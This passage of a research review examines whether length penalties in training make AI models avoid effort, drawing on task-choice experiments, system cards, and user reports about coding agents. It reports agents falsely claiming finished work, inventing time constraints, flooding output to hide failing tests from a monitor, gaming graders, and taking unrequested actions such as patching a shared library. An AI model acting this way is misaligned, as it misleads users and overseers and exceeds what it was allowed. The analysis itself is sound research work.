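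The runs without a length charge are also a reason for caution about the MATS results. When there was no drift penalty either, the model's use of the shorter form ranged from 0% to 100% between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Training can push a model strongly toward one of two equally good options by chance, so a comparison between two individual trained models, such as the spelling test, may pick up a chance difference. The figure of 2.3 standard deviations doesn't account for this, because it covers only the variation between attempts by the same model.

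### Larger models and agents

All the models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, and most commercial models are probably much larger. The MATS researchers say it is unclear whether their findings would hold for larger models, and nobody appears to have repeated their spelling or coding tests on one. Habits that a larger model learns on one task might affect its other work less, but it might also find more opportunities to take shortcuts.

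The limited evidence from large models comes from observing finished models. Clark and colleagues collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine of them, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. They translated each sentence into Japanese and back to get a paraphrase with the same meaning. The models left out the optional "that" in relative clauses such as "the job you hate" more often than the paraphrases did, and they used rare word combinations more often. In Olmo, a family of smaller open models, differences of this kind grew from the base model to the chat model, and again to the reasoning model.

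A length penalty would explain this pattern, but so would other parts of training, and the developers of most of these models haven't said whether they used one. The trend also isn't uniform, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text harder to read.

OpenAI tracked how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning of two of its large models, o3 and GPT-5.1, over the course of training. It found no substantial decline on average, but on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, including science questions with a hint, the chain of thought became shorter and less informative. This is closer to the fear about length penalties than to the MATS result. But OpenAI observed ordinary training runs and didn't compare runs with and without a penalty, so its results don't show what caused the change.

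There is even less evidence about agents, because neither experiment involved a model that opens files, runs programs and decides when a job is finished. Some developers' training may affect such work directly, without any transfer from mathematics, since Moonshot's token budgets for Kimi K3 cover the text of tool calls. To find out whether a penalty applied only to math changes an agent's behavior, researchers would have to train the same large model several times with the penalty and several times without it, then give every version the same long jobs that require tools.

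## Do models choose the smaller task when they may choose?

The penalized model that left methods out of a program may have learned only to end its answer once nothing was left to change, a habit that can shorten output without the model comparing amounts of work. A choice between two jobs is better evidence of a preference. Suppose a model can sort either 80 words or 160 and must name its choice before it starts. Naming either list takes about one token, so a habit of ending answers early doesn't by itself favor the shorter one. If the model keeps picking the 80 words, something about the work ahead is affecting its choice.

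Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices that have real consequences for the people making them. To study a language model's revealed preferences, researchers have to make it do the task it picks. Much of the earlier research had asked models to rank outcomes they would never face, such as receiving a kayak. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from 10 developers do the tasks they picked.

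### A choice between *n* items and 2*n*

In each trial, Wang and colleagues showed a model two lists of the same kind of work, one twice as long as the other, in random order. They told the model to pick one, name it on the first line, and then complete it without showing any working. They gave the model no reason to prefer either list.

Three kinds of work were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, writing numbers as Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, writing metaphors for abstract ideas, and inventing humorous meanings for acronyms. The smallest choice was between 5 and 10 items, and the largest was between 80 and 160. Metaphors take more words each, so their largest choice was between 16 and 32. Each model chose 30 times at each of five pairs of sizes, making 150 choices for each kind of work and 900 in all.

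For each model and kind of work, the researchers then fitted a curve,

*P*(chose shorter) = *σ*(*a* + *b* × log₂ *T*),

where *T* is the average number of tokens the shorter list took to complete and *σ* is the sigmoid function. The constant *b* measures how much stronger the pull toward the shorter list gets each time the job doubles in length. If *a* were −3 and *b* were 0.5 (invented values), the model would choose the shorter list half the time when it took 64 tokens, 73% of the time at 256 tokens and 88% at 1,024.

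Next they averaged the height of the curve over the range of lengths typical for that model, leaving out the shortest and longest tenths. In the invented example, the average between 64 and 1,024 tokens is 0.72. An average above 0.5 means the model leaned toward the shorter list, and below 0.5 toward the longer one. The tedium gap is the average for tedious work minus the average for creative work. Measuring length in tokens instead of items makes the comparison fairer, because ten metaphors take far more writing than ten Roman numerals.

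At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter list more often when the work was tedious, which Wang and colleagues call tedium aversion. The gap tended to be larger in models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many capability tests. The researchers report separate correlations for models that always reason before answering and models that never do, but none for all 20 models together. They also refitted the trend across the whole set, leaving out one developer's models at a time, and found it was weakest without Google's Gemini models.

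| Models | Number | Correlation between gap and capability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason first | 9 | 0.83 (*p* = 0.01) | 0.79 (*p* = 0.01) |
| Never reason first | 9 | 0.58 (*p* = 0.10) | 0.28 (*p* = 0.47) |
| All except Gemini | 17 | 0.49 (*p* = 0.05) | 0.40 (*p* = 0.11) |

The trend is reasonably clear for the reasoning models, but the sample is only nine models, and chance could easily have produced the figures for the non-reasoning ones. The correlation stayed positive in both groups when the researchers replaced the index with each of six other measures, including release date and scores on graduate-level science questions. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, although two of those measures covered only six or seven of the nine models in each group.

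### Is it the tokens or the tedium?

A model with a general aversion to producing tokens should choose the shorter list for creative work too. The tedium gap would not reflect this aversion, because it measures only the difference between the two kinds of work. Three hypothetical models illustrate the problem.

| Invented model | Average chance of choosing the shorter list, tedious work | Same, creative work | Gap |
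|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids all tokens equally | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Avoids only tedious work | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Seeks out creative work | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The model that avoids all tokens has no gap, and the one that seeks out creative work has a large gap without avoiding anything, so it matters which side of the gap changes as models become more capable. Among the non-reasoning models, the gap grew mainly because more capable models chose shorter tedious lists. Among the reasoning models, it also grew because more capable models chose longer creative lists, which is the opposite of what an aversion to tokens would cause. Across all 20 models, the tendency to choose short creative lists had no relation to capability (*r* = −0.03).

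Wang and colleagues conclude that models aren't simply saving tokens, and other parts of their study support this. When they invited the models to write about anything at any length, the more capable ones tended to write longer essays, though the correlation was modest (0.43, *p* = 0.06). When they gave the models "free time" with a terminal and web access, the more capable ones made more tool calls (correlation 0.65) and more often used all ten allowed turns instead of ending the session early. Some of that reflects competence, since weaker models often got confused by the tools and quit. Still, if training had made models averse to producing any token, they would probably have written very little when they had no assignment.

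The researchers also report that models seek "leisure". They took essays that models had written when free to write anything and had a language model invent questions that those essays could have answered. Offered one of these questions and an ordinary question from the website Quora, nearly every model preferred the "leisure" question. It had to write an answer either way, so "leisure" here doesn't mean idleness. The most popular type of question would typically be chosen over the least popular 97% of the time. The kind of work evidently has a strong effect on what models choose, so a preference for less of one kind can't be taken as a preference for less work in general.

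### Other explanations for the gap

The contrast between tedious and creative work doesn't rule out length penalties as a cause, because these tasks also differ in how a developer would score them in training. A program can check a temperature conversion or a sorted list, and the published length penalties mostly apply to problems with checkable answers. To score the vividness of a metaphor, developers would have to use something like a reward model, and many reward models gave longer answers higher scores. A model trained on both kinds of task could learn to keep checkable work short and write more for creative work, whether or not the checkable work was dull. Researchers could test this by offering models dull work that is hard to check, such as writing 160 nearly identical product descriptions, and interesting work that is easy to check, such as puzzles.

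A longer checkable list is also more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each conversion right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of completing 80 without a mistake but only a 20% chance of completing 160. A model choosing for the best chance of a perfect list would pick the shorter one even if effort had no effect on its choice. A list of jokes can't fail in the same way. Better models make fewer mistakes, so if this explains the gap, the gap should shrink as models become more capable, unless better models are also much better at predicting their mistakes.

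The tedium gap may grow with capability partly because weaker models were choosing by position rather than by task. In a separate test, where models chose between two professional assignments, Llama 3.3 70B favored whichever one came first by odds of 257 to 1. The tedium test randomized the order, so such a bias would look like indifference to length and pull the gap toward zero. In the study's other two choice tests, models that didn't reason before answering had much stronger position biases on average. Several kinds of preference also became stronger and more consistent as capability increased, and the tedium gap may partly reflect the same trend.

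Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers reward AI models for doing tedious jobs and hope to sell that service, so they have no reason to want models to be averse to tedium. But this argument is about what developers intended, and training can reward things nobody intended, as it did when reward models gave padded answers higher scores.

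The preference could also come from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it by people. People complain about alphabetizing, so a model that imitates them might avoid it. Comparing the finished models with their base models, which have only been through pretraining, would help settle this, but the researchers had no access to the base models.

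Wang and colleagues measured effort in output tokens, including any reasoning. Token count is a sensible measure of the computing involved, but it may not capture the private cost of effort in agency theory. If a model does have such a cost, nobody knows whether it is proportional to tokens. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation and call tokens the best available proxy.

The test also can't show whether the preference is strong enough to count as an aversion. The model gave up nothing by choosing the shorter list, because nothing in the prompt suggested that anyone needed the longer one. So even a model with a very slight preference, like the worker whose cost of care was only 0.03, could pick the shorter list nearly every time. Choosing the smaller of two permitted jobs is also different from leaving an assigned job unfinished, a problem that Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*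 covers separately in its advice to users.

### Do Claude models prefer easier tasks?

Developers have begun to measure task preferences too. Anthropic includes the results in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. For the card on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs, according to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the card. Ratings of the tasks' helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the strongest predictors of which task a model preferred.

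Mythos Preview had the highest correlation between preference and difficulty of any model tested. It was also the first with a statistically significant preference for agency, meaning complex tasks that leave room for independent exploration. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* likewise says the model leans toward complex tasks with unclear boundaries. Mythos Preview therefore preferred harder work, though we can't tell from a ranking among models how strong that preference was.

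Anthropic has released newer models since then, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his review of their system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that the model welfare assessment "contained few surprises". Mythos Preview's task preferences were reported under the same heading, so a sharp reversal of those preferences seems unlikely, though this is only one reader's impression.

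Harder tasks usually take more tokens, and Hu and Wang found that models reasoned longer on harder problems. A model with a strong aversion to tokens should therefore lean toward easy tasks, but Mythos Preview leaned toward hard ones. However, hard tasks tend to have other attractions. For example, help with a hard problem may be worth more to the person asking, and helpfulness was one of the strongest predictors of the model's choices.

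A preference for hard tasks also doesn't conflict with tedium aversion. Sorting 160 words is long but easy, and a model could prefer a difficult proof to an easy one while still choosing to sort 80 words rather than 160. The card's comparisons varied the kind of task, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the kind fixed and varied the amount. A test of effort aversion on hard work would vary the amount of a difficult task, for instance by offering a choice between two difficult proofs and four.

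### Does reported motivation predict effort?

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models rate their motivation from 0 to 100 before attempting a wide range of tasks. The models tended to give high ratings to coding and other technical tasks, and lower ratings to repetitive ones such as counting from 1 to 1 billion. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when the researchers asked twice. They also seemed to have two components, one combining interest, value and challenge, and the other combining mastery with a lack of fear. Challenge was therefore associated with wanting to do a task, which fits the preference for difficulty in Anthropic's results.

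The models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and none was a reasoning model, so a penalty on reasoning tokens is unlikely to have caused their low ratings for repetitive work. Pretraining on human complaints is a more plausible cause, at least for statements about motivation, which are easy to imitate.

The ratings predicted choices made in separate sessions. The researchers offered each model a pair of tasks, had it carry out the one it picked, and then offered the same pair again. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other, but when it switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

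Motivation reported before a task was more weakly linked to effort. It had a correlation of about 0.3 with another language model's rating of the effort in the response, and about 0.2 with the response's length in tokens, so it accounted for only around 4% of the variation in length. Even these correlations are hard to interpret, because some tasks are impossible. A request to count to a billion gets a low motivation rating and a poor completion score, but a model couldn't finish it however motivated it was.

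A better test is to keep the task the same and change the motivation. Nahum and colleagues did this by adding a sentence to the start of the task. Promising $1,000 for success or threatening punishment raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task. Encouraging sentences had mixed effects on the work itself, while discouraging ones reliably led to worse and shorter responses. One discouraging sentence described the task as probably too difficult and included the words "there is no point in trying hard". A model that works less after reading this may have lost motivation in some functional sense, or it may be following what amounts to an instruction to do less.

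### Does promised payment make models work harder?

Economists measure human effort with short, dull tasks whose results depend on how hard people try, and they often vary the pay. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a table, and solving a small Sudoku. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts, so every row below averages 3,680 attempts.

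| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 68.5% |
| No payment | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no payment | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |

The promise made no detectable difference. With this many attempts, an average effect of much more than two percentage points would probably have shown up. The researchers also looked at models and tasks separately, in case opposite effects had cancelled out, and found only small differences in both directions, with no pattern.

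Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust, because each request triggers a fixed process and the model always does its utmost. That doesn't describe reasoning models, which can reason for more or less time on the same question. The experiment left them little room to do so, because it set reasoning effort to high where a model allowed it and marked a response wrong if it exceeded 2,048 tokens, reasoning included. On the Sudoku, which models solved only 25% of the time under the neutral prompt, a model that tried harder might have run into the limit. On addition, models scored 100%, so trying harder couldn't raise their score. The researchers also compared accuracy between prompts, not token counts, so a model could have worked longer for the money without their noticing.

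Payment can change a worker's effort only if the worker values the money, and a chatbot has no way to spend fifty cents. The absence of an effect therefore doesn't show that a model has no cost of effort, since a model with a substantial cost of effort but no use for cash would behave the same way. Payoffs stated as points in a game give a model a clearer goal to pursue.

Researchers could also offer a model something it has been seen to choose, such as a more interesting task afterwards. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve performance by using models' own preferences as incentives, with no reliable effect. A preference strong enough to decide between two tasks may therefore be too weak, or of the wrong kind, to change how well a model does a task it is given.

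## Why do deployed agents stop before the work is finished?

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often stopped partway through large tasks, claimed to have finished, and gave poor reasons for stopping. Picking the shorter list in the task-choice experiments broke no rule, but these agents stopped against instructions.

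In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't add any way to interrupt the program, and it did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach".

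Telling Opus 4.5 to be thorough was not enough. Greenblatt made it go through a checklist before ending a session and had a second model review the work. When the reviewer pointed out missing parts, Opus 4.5 sometimes cited time constraints, although it had none. He then set up a program that kept the session open until Opus 4.5 wrote a particular sentence stating that it had completed the task and the checklist. Sometimes it wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. Other times, it checked his criteria for stopping, found that its work didn't meet them, and stopped anyway.

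When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually replied immediately that it hadn't. Once, it also agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. He gives that reply little weight, because a model's account of its own motives may be no more accurate than what another model could infer from the transcript.

This account comes from one experienced user, who gives no counts and assigns agents unusually long jobs that are hard to check. He found the problem milder in Opus 4.6. In both models, it mostly appeared after the model had done a lot of work.

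### A length penalty and its rivals

Greenblatt suspects that a penalty on length, time or cost during training taught the models to stop. Even a small penalty could have been enough, because developers probably train on shorter tasks than he assigns, and a grader often can't measure the last bit of progress he wants, while a length penalty still applies in full.

Suppose 100,000 more tokens would raise the value of a piece of work from 0.80 to 0.86, but the grader's score would rise by only a third of that, or 0.02 (all these numbers are invented). At a penalty of 0.0000003 per token, the extra work lowers the reward by 0.03, so training favors stopping. If the score rose by the full 0.06, training would favor continuing. Over many rounds of training, stopping at such points could become a habit strong enough to override a user's instruction to continue.

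Another possible cause of early stopping is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When a session outgrows the window, the software around the model either ends the session or replaces older text with a summary, which may leave out something the agent needs. If this often ruined attempts during training, attempts that ended just before the limit would have scored better, even without a length penalty.

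That fits Opus 4.5, which often stopped just before it filled its 200,000-token window. It fits Opus 4.6 less well, because that model tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens in a million-token window. However, it may have learned this behavior while training with a smaller window.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, connects early stopping with context limits. It describes agentic "laziness", in which models stop too soon, give incomplete answers or cut corners. Agents in reinforcement learning had been reaching the context limit more often, so Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the context window it had used. The model could then learn to wrap up near the limit and keep working when the limit was far away. Anthropic reports that this, along with other measures, helped reduce laziness. If information about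 the limit makes an agent persist, some earlier stopping probably came from not knowing how much room was left, but the other measures make it hard to say what share.

Training against repetition is another possible cause. Models sometimes get stuck repeating the same step, and training that discourages this could also teach them to leave any situation that resembles a loop. Greenblatt's agents often stopped after a stretch without visible progress, which fits this explanation. But a length penalty would favor stopping at the same points, because the tokens used there had produced little progress.

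An agent could also stop early by mistake, without any tendency to save work. During a long task, it may have many opportunities to decide that it has finished, and one wrong decision ends the session. If there are 50 such opportunities and the agent has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping at each, it will stop early 64% of the time. The opposite mistake, continuing after the work is finished, would only add some unnecessary work even if it were equally common, and users are less likely to notice that.

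Greenblatt doubts that such mistakes explain most of what he saw. The models kept stopping early after he had told them very clearly to be thorough, and he hadn't seen them be unreasonably thorough. But he also reports that Opus 4.6 spent too much time on unproductive steps when he gave it a very detailed checklist.

One reader of Greenblatt's report had heard that training environments commonly check only part of the task they set. This is hearsay, but it would explain why the models he described tended to skip the trickier parts of a job, where a program can't easily check whether the work is complete. If a grader tests three of five requested features, a model can skip the other two and still get full reward. With a length penalty, skipping those two raises the reward. Incomplete checks and length penalties may therefore have combined to make the models skip work.

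When several agents share a project, one agent's mistake can also spread to the others. Greenblatt saw agents write in shared notes that a whole project was complete, and later agents often repeated this despite contrary evidence. Another commenter suggested that models learned to wrap things up from stories in their pretraining data.

### Agents that do too much

Some users report the opposite problem. Haoxing Du, who works on AI models for weather forecasting, saw in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 a drive to keep going, which Du called a "yearn for the next token". When Du asked Opus 4.6 for help with a script and mentioned planning to run it on another machine, the model started looking for a free processor so it could launch the script itself. Another time, Du left a chat by writing "bye for now I'm busy", and the agent took this as permission to start the experiments it had just proposed.

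Du admits that these instructions could have been clearer, and suggests that developers had trained the models to persist because early agents gave up so easily. A colleague's example is harder to attribute to vague wording. An agent found that a software library lacked a feature it needed, so without being asked, it copied the library, added a change to the main version that others used, and reinstalled it.

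Du's and Greenblatt's reports can both be accurate, because Du describes extra actions taken to move a task forward, while Greenblatt describes long jobs on which the models had already done a great deal of work. A length penalty could produce both kinds of behavior if extra actions tended to raise the training score by more than the penalty lowered it early in a task, but not late in one. But Du's examples are evidence against a reluctance to do any work at all.

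One reader of Redwood Research's blog found that Claude runs longer without stopping than OpenAI's coding models do. Another agreed that OpenAI's models "give up" more often and wondered whether a higher length penalty was the reason. Neither company has published the figures needed to check this, so the only evidence for the guess is the behavior it is meant to explain.

### Guessing what the grader will check

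Yuqian Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* gives an explanation that doesn't depend on length. While training and evaluating coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests an evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy tests of their own, and declare the task done as soon as those passed.

Fu illustrates this with an example from research at Google DeepMind. An agent is asked to write tests and then a program that passes them. It writes a test that checks that the program returns an empty list when given one, then writes a program that always returns an empty list. The test is correct and the program passes it, but the program is useless.

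The agents Fu describes don't tamper with the tests or hard-code the expected answers, so monitors that look for cheating don't flag them. Fu attributes their behavior to what OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research call reward seeking, in which a model predicts what its grader will reward and acts on that prediction. An agent that expects a shallow check will stop once its work is good enough to pass one.

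Some figures Fu cites make this account less convincing as a general explanation. In an OpenAI training run aimed only at capability, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, which are more like coding jobs, the share stayed at zero. In conversations representative of ordinary use, GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation about 10% of the time, and GPT-5.1 about 4%. These figures don't refute Fu, since a model can respond to an imagined grader without writing about it, but they do mean that most early stops probably show no visible sign that the model is guessing about a grader.

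An agent's guess about the grader can explain why it might treat its work as good enough, but not why it stops there instead of doing a little more to be safe. Something has to make further work slightly unattractive, which could be a length penalty, the risk of filling the context window, or the chance that another edit will break a passing test.

### What system cards measure

Anthropic published some figures on laziness in May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes four tests of diligence.

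| Task | What counts as a failure | Opus 4.8 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace a value through misleading code | A wrong answer after a lazy investigation | 0% | Opus 4.7: 25% |
| Summarize a coding session that went partly wrong | Not mentioning important failures | 3.7% | Mythos Preview: 27.6% |
| Analyze data that contains faulty entries | Reporting a false number | 0% | No earlier Claude model had a perfect score |
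| Give the exact command for an unfamiliar tool | Guessing, or confirming a colleague's wrong example | Near-perfect | More than a tenfold improvement on Opus 4.7 |

In the first test, for example, one function might silently cap a number that another function passes to it. A model that reads only the variable names will guess wrong, because finding the cap requires following the number through several files.

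None of these tests gives an agent a long job and records whether it finishes. For the summaries, the researchers supplied a session that had already gone wrong and worded their request so that the model wouldn't resume the work. Anthropic calls all four tests "toy" evaluations and warns that they are less informative about long sessions, where it considers Claude most likely to fail in these ways.

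People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it stopped early, often paused to ask unnecessary questions, and sometimes told them to go to bed. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the card with the company's internal discussions. Its review mentions a prominent pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation, and adds that researchers had reported "interpretability evidence suggesting awareness of the shortcut", meaning evidence from the model's internal activity. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable. If that evidence holds up, some early stops are not just mistakes about whether the work is done.

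Anthropic's monitoring caught one session in which Opus 4.8 produced extra output so that it would be allowed to stop, which is hard to explain as saving tokens. A second model, meant to keep Opus 4.8 from finishing too soon, read the last 400 kilobytes of the session and told Opus 4.8 to continue if it saw failing tests. Opus 4.8 concluded that some of those failures didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large volume of passing test output to push the failures out of the part the second model could read. Anthropic describes such behavior as very rare.

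The card is also relevant to Fu's account. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic considered this the most concerning trend in the model's training, but found no resulting increase in unwanted behavior.

*The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026), an unsigned commentary on the card, goes further, arguing that training made the model diligent where a grader can see and taught it to save effort everywhere else. As evidence, it quotes two sessions from the card. In one, a user asked the agent to watch automated tests until they passed. The agent kept reporting that it was "babysitting" them after its monitoring had lapsed, and admitted the lapse only when asked. In the other, a user wanted to check billing figures produced by a scan, and the agent said it was done once the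 scan had run.

Both sessions resemble what Greenblatt saw, but neither shows a motive. An agent that loses track of a background process will wrongly report that the process is running, whether or not it is saving effort. Another difficulty for the commentary is that Anthropic found less misleading reporting in Opus 4.8 than in earlier models, even as speculation about graders grew. The commentary's explanation is that the remaining laziness occurs where the tests can't detect it. That may be true, but the card's results can't confirm it.

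### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip maker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. According to Nolan, she concluded that the tool had become "lazy", breaking off its reasoning early, avoiding responsibility, and choosing the easiest or fastest action over the best one.

The audit had found that the depth of the model's reasoning fell by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. He pointed out that a new setting hid the reasoning from users and stored transcripts without reducing it, which had probably affected the analysis. He also gave dates for the two changes that could have reduced the reasoning itself. The model had decided for itself how long to reason since February 9, when Opus 4.6 launched, and the default effort had been medium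 since March 3.

On April 23, three weeks after the audit, Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traces the complaints to three changes and dates the lower effort setting one day later than Cherny did.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found the tool less intelligent |
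| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

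The bug came from an attempt to reduce the computing needed to resume a session. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it went on deleting all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, which made it look careless. The repeated deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits faster than before.

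These changes altered the agent's settings and the text it received but left the model's weights the same. Even so, an effort setting, a software bug and two sentences of instructions made people think the model itself had got worse. Anthropic's staff had full access to the system and still needed more than a week to find the bug. Someone who sees only an agent's output is much less able to tell whether training made it lazy.

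However, the three changes can't explain everything in the audit, because reasoning had already fallen by late February and the earliest change began in March. The remaining causes on Cherny's list are the hidden transcripts and the launch of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had new weights as well as a new way of deciding how long to reason, so training may have contributed to what Laurenzo measured.

The instruction to write less can't have caused any of the neglect that Laurenzo measured, because Anthropic added it on April 16, two weeks after the audit. It told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Cherny's reply confirms the order of events, because he described medium effort as the current default, and Anthropic abandoned that default on April 7.

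Press coverage has linked the audit's findings to Anthropic's attempt to make the model more concise. In July, Nolan described the audit and then wrote that Anthropic had blamed several programming issues, including that attempt. Anthropic listed the attempt among the causes of users' complaints in general, but a reader of the article would conclude that it explained the audit's findings.

The instruction's measured effect was also modest. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but when Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction limited what the model wrote to the user, not how many files it opened or how long it reasoned, yet the code still got worse when the instruction was combined with other prompt changes.

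### What would connect these cases to a length penalty?

Nolan's article opens with a case that is easy to blame on a length penalty. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one and fix what it could. The agent claimed to have done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

A length penalty could have taught a model to do this, and so could training that graded the report and not the files. A context limit could also have caused it. If each file took 3,000 tokens (an invented figure), all 80 would need 240,000, more than Opus 4.5 could hold at once. All three explanations predict what the user discovered, so the discovery doesn't show which is right.

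Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Fortune that when developers overcorrect for the wordiness that human graders rewarded, models quietly do less than people ask. He offered no data linking this to a particular agent.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Context limit | At the same point in the same job, tell the agent that different amounts of the window remain | It stops sooner when it has less room left |
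| Guess about the grader | Tell the agent to expect either a quick check or a complete one | It works longer when it expects the complete check |
| Training against loops | Compare stalled jobs with steadily advancing ones of the same length | It stops mostly after stalls |
| Unreliable judgment | Count needless extra work as well as early stops | Both errors are about equally common |
| Length penalty | Train versions of the same model with no penalty, a small one and a large one | It stops sooner as the penalty grows |

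Anyone with access to an agent could run the first four tests. The last requires access to the training system, which only the developer has for commercial models. A developer could also search its training records for attempts that left work unfinished but scored higher than more complete attempts because they were shorter. At a minimum, it could disclose whether it penalized length on agentic tasks and whether the penalty applied to failed attempts.

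No developer appears to have published such evidence for any of the agents in these reports. The closest is in Anthropic's account of the Claude Code complaints, where Anthropic lists model training among the tools it used to reduce Opus 4.7's tendency to be wordy. Anthropic doesn't say what the training rewarded or penalized. Opus 4.7 also came out on April 16, too late to be included in Laurenzo's audit, and Greenblatt was describing earlier models.

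A length penalty could plausibly make agents stop early, since in controlled experiments on small models, a penalized model left out parts of a program. But the developers that have described their length penalties most openly, such as Moonshot and Naver, are not the ones whose agents draw complaints about stopping early. Most of those complaints concern Claude, and Anthropic has not said whether it trained Claude with a length penalty.

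## Is the result an aversion to effort or a habit of brevity?

Even if a developer confirmed that it had trained an agent with a length penalty, we wouldn't know what the agent had learned. Training may have only reinforced brief answers and quick methods, which the model keeps using because they once scored well, much as the clerk kept writing short letters. Or the model may have learned to value saving work enough to sacrifice other things for it. Either could lead it to leave the same job half done, but only the second involves the private cost of effort that agency theory assumes.

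### A robot that runs for the nearest exit

A textbook example shows how a penalty for every step can make stopping soon more valuable than stopping in the right place. In *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a robot moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. Two squares are exits, one worth +1 and the other, directly below it, worth −1. Each move goes as intended 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot slips to one side or the other. Every step before the exit also adds a fixed amount to the total, usually a small negative one.

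The best policy, meaning the best move for each square, depends on what a step costs.

| Cost per step | Best policy, according to the textbook |
|---|---|
| Above 1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to the good exit, at the risk of slipping into the bad one |
| 0.04 | Take the long way round where the shortcut passes the bad exit |
| Below 0.0221 | Take no risk at all, even if that means walking into a wall again and again |
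| Negative, so that steps earn reward | Stay away from both exits |

When a robot is penalized for each step, its behavior follows from the arithmetic alone. Russell and Norvig's joke that such a robot "does not enjoy living in this environment" describes a minus sign in a formula.

The first threshold seems to be slightly too low. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, shows the best moves for step penalties above the same figure, but her robot still heads for the good exit from the square beside the bad one. Allowing for slips, a robot that heads for the good exit from that square takes 2.33 steps on average and collects an average exit reward of 0.75. If it heads for the bad exit, it takes 1.38 steps and collects −0.82. Choosing the good exit therefore adds 1.57 to the reward and 0.95 to the number of steps, so the robot should head straight for the bad exit only when the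 penalty exceeds about 1.65 per step.

The worker in the bonus example made the same kind of comparison, taking care only if the extra chance of a bonus was worth the effort. A large enough penalty for continuing can make a bad ending the best available choice, even for a skilled agent that makes no mistakes.

### What the robot does when steps become free

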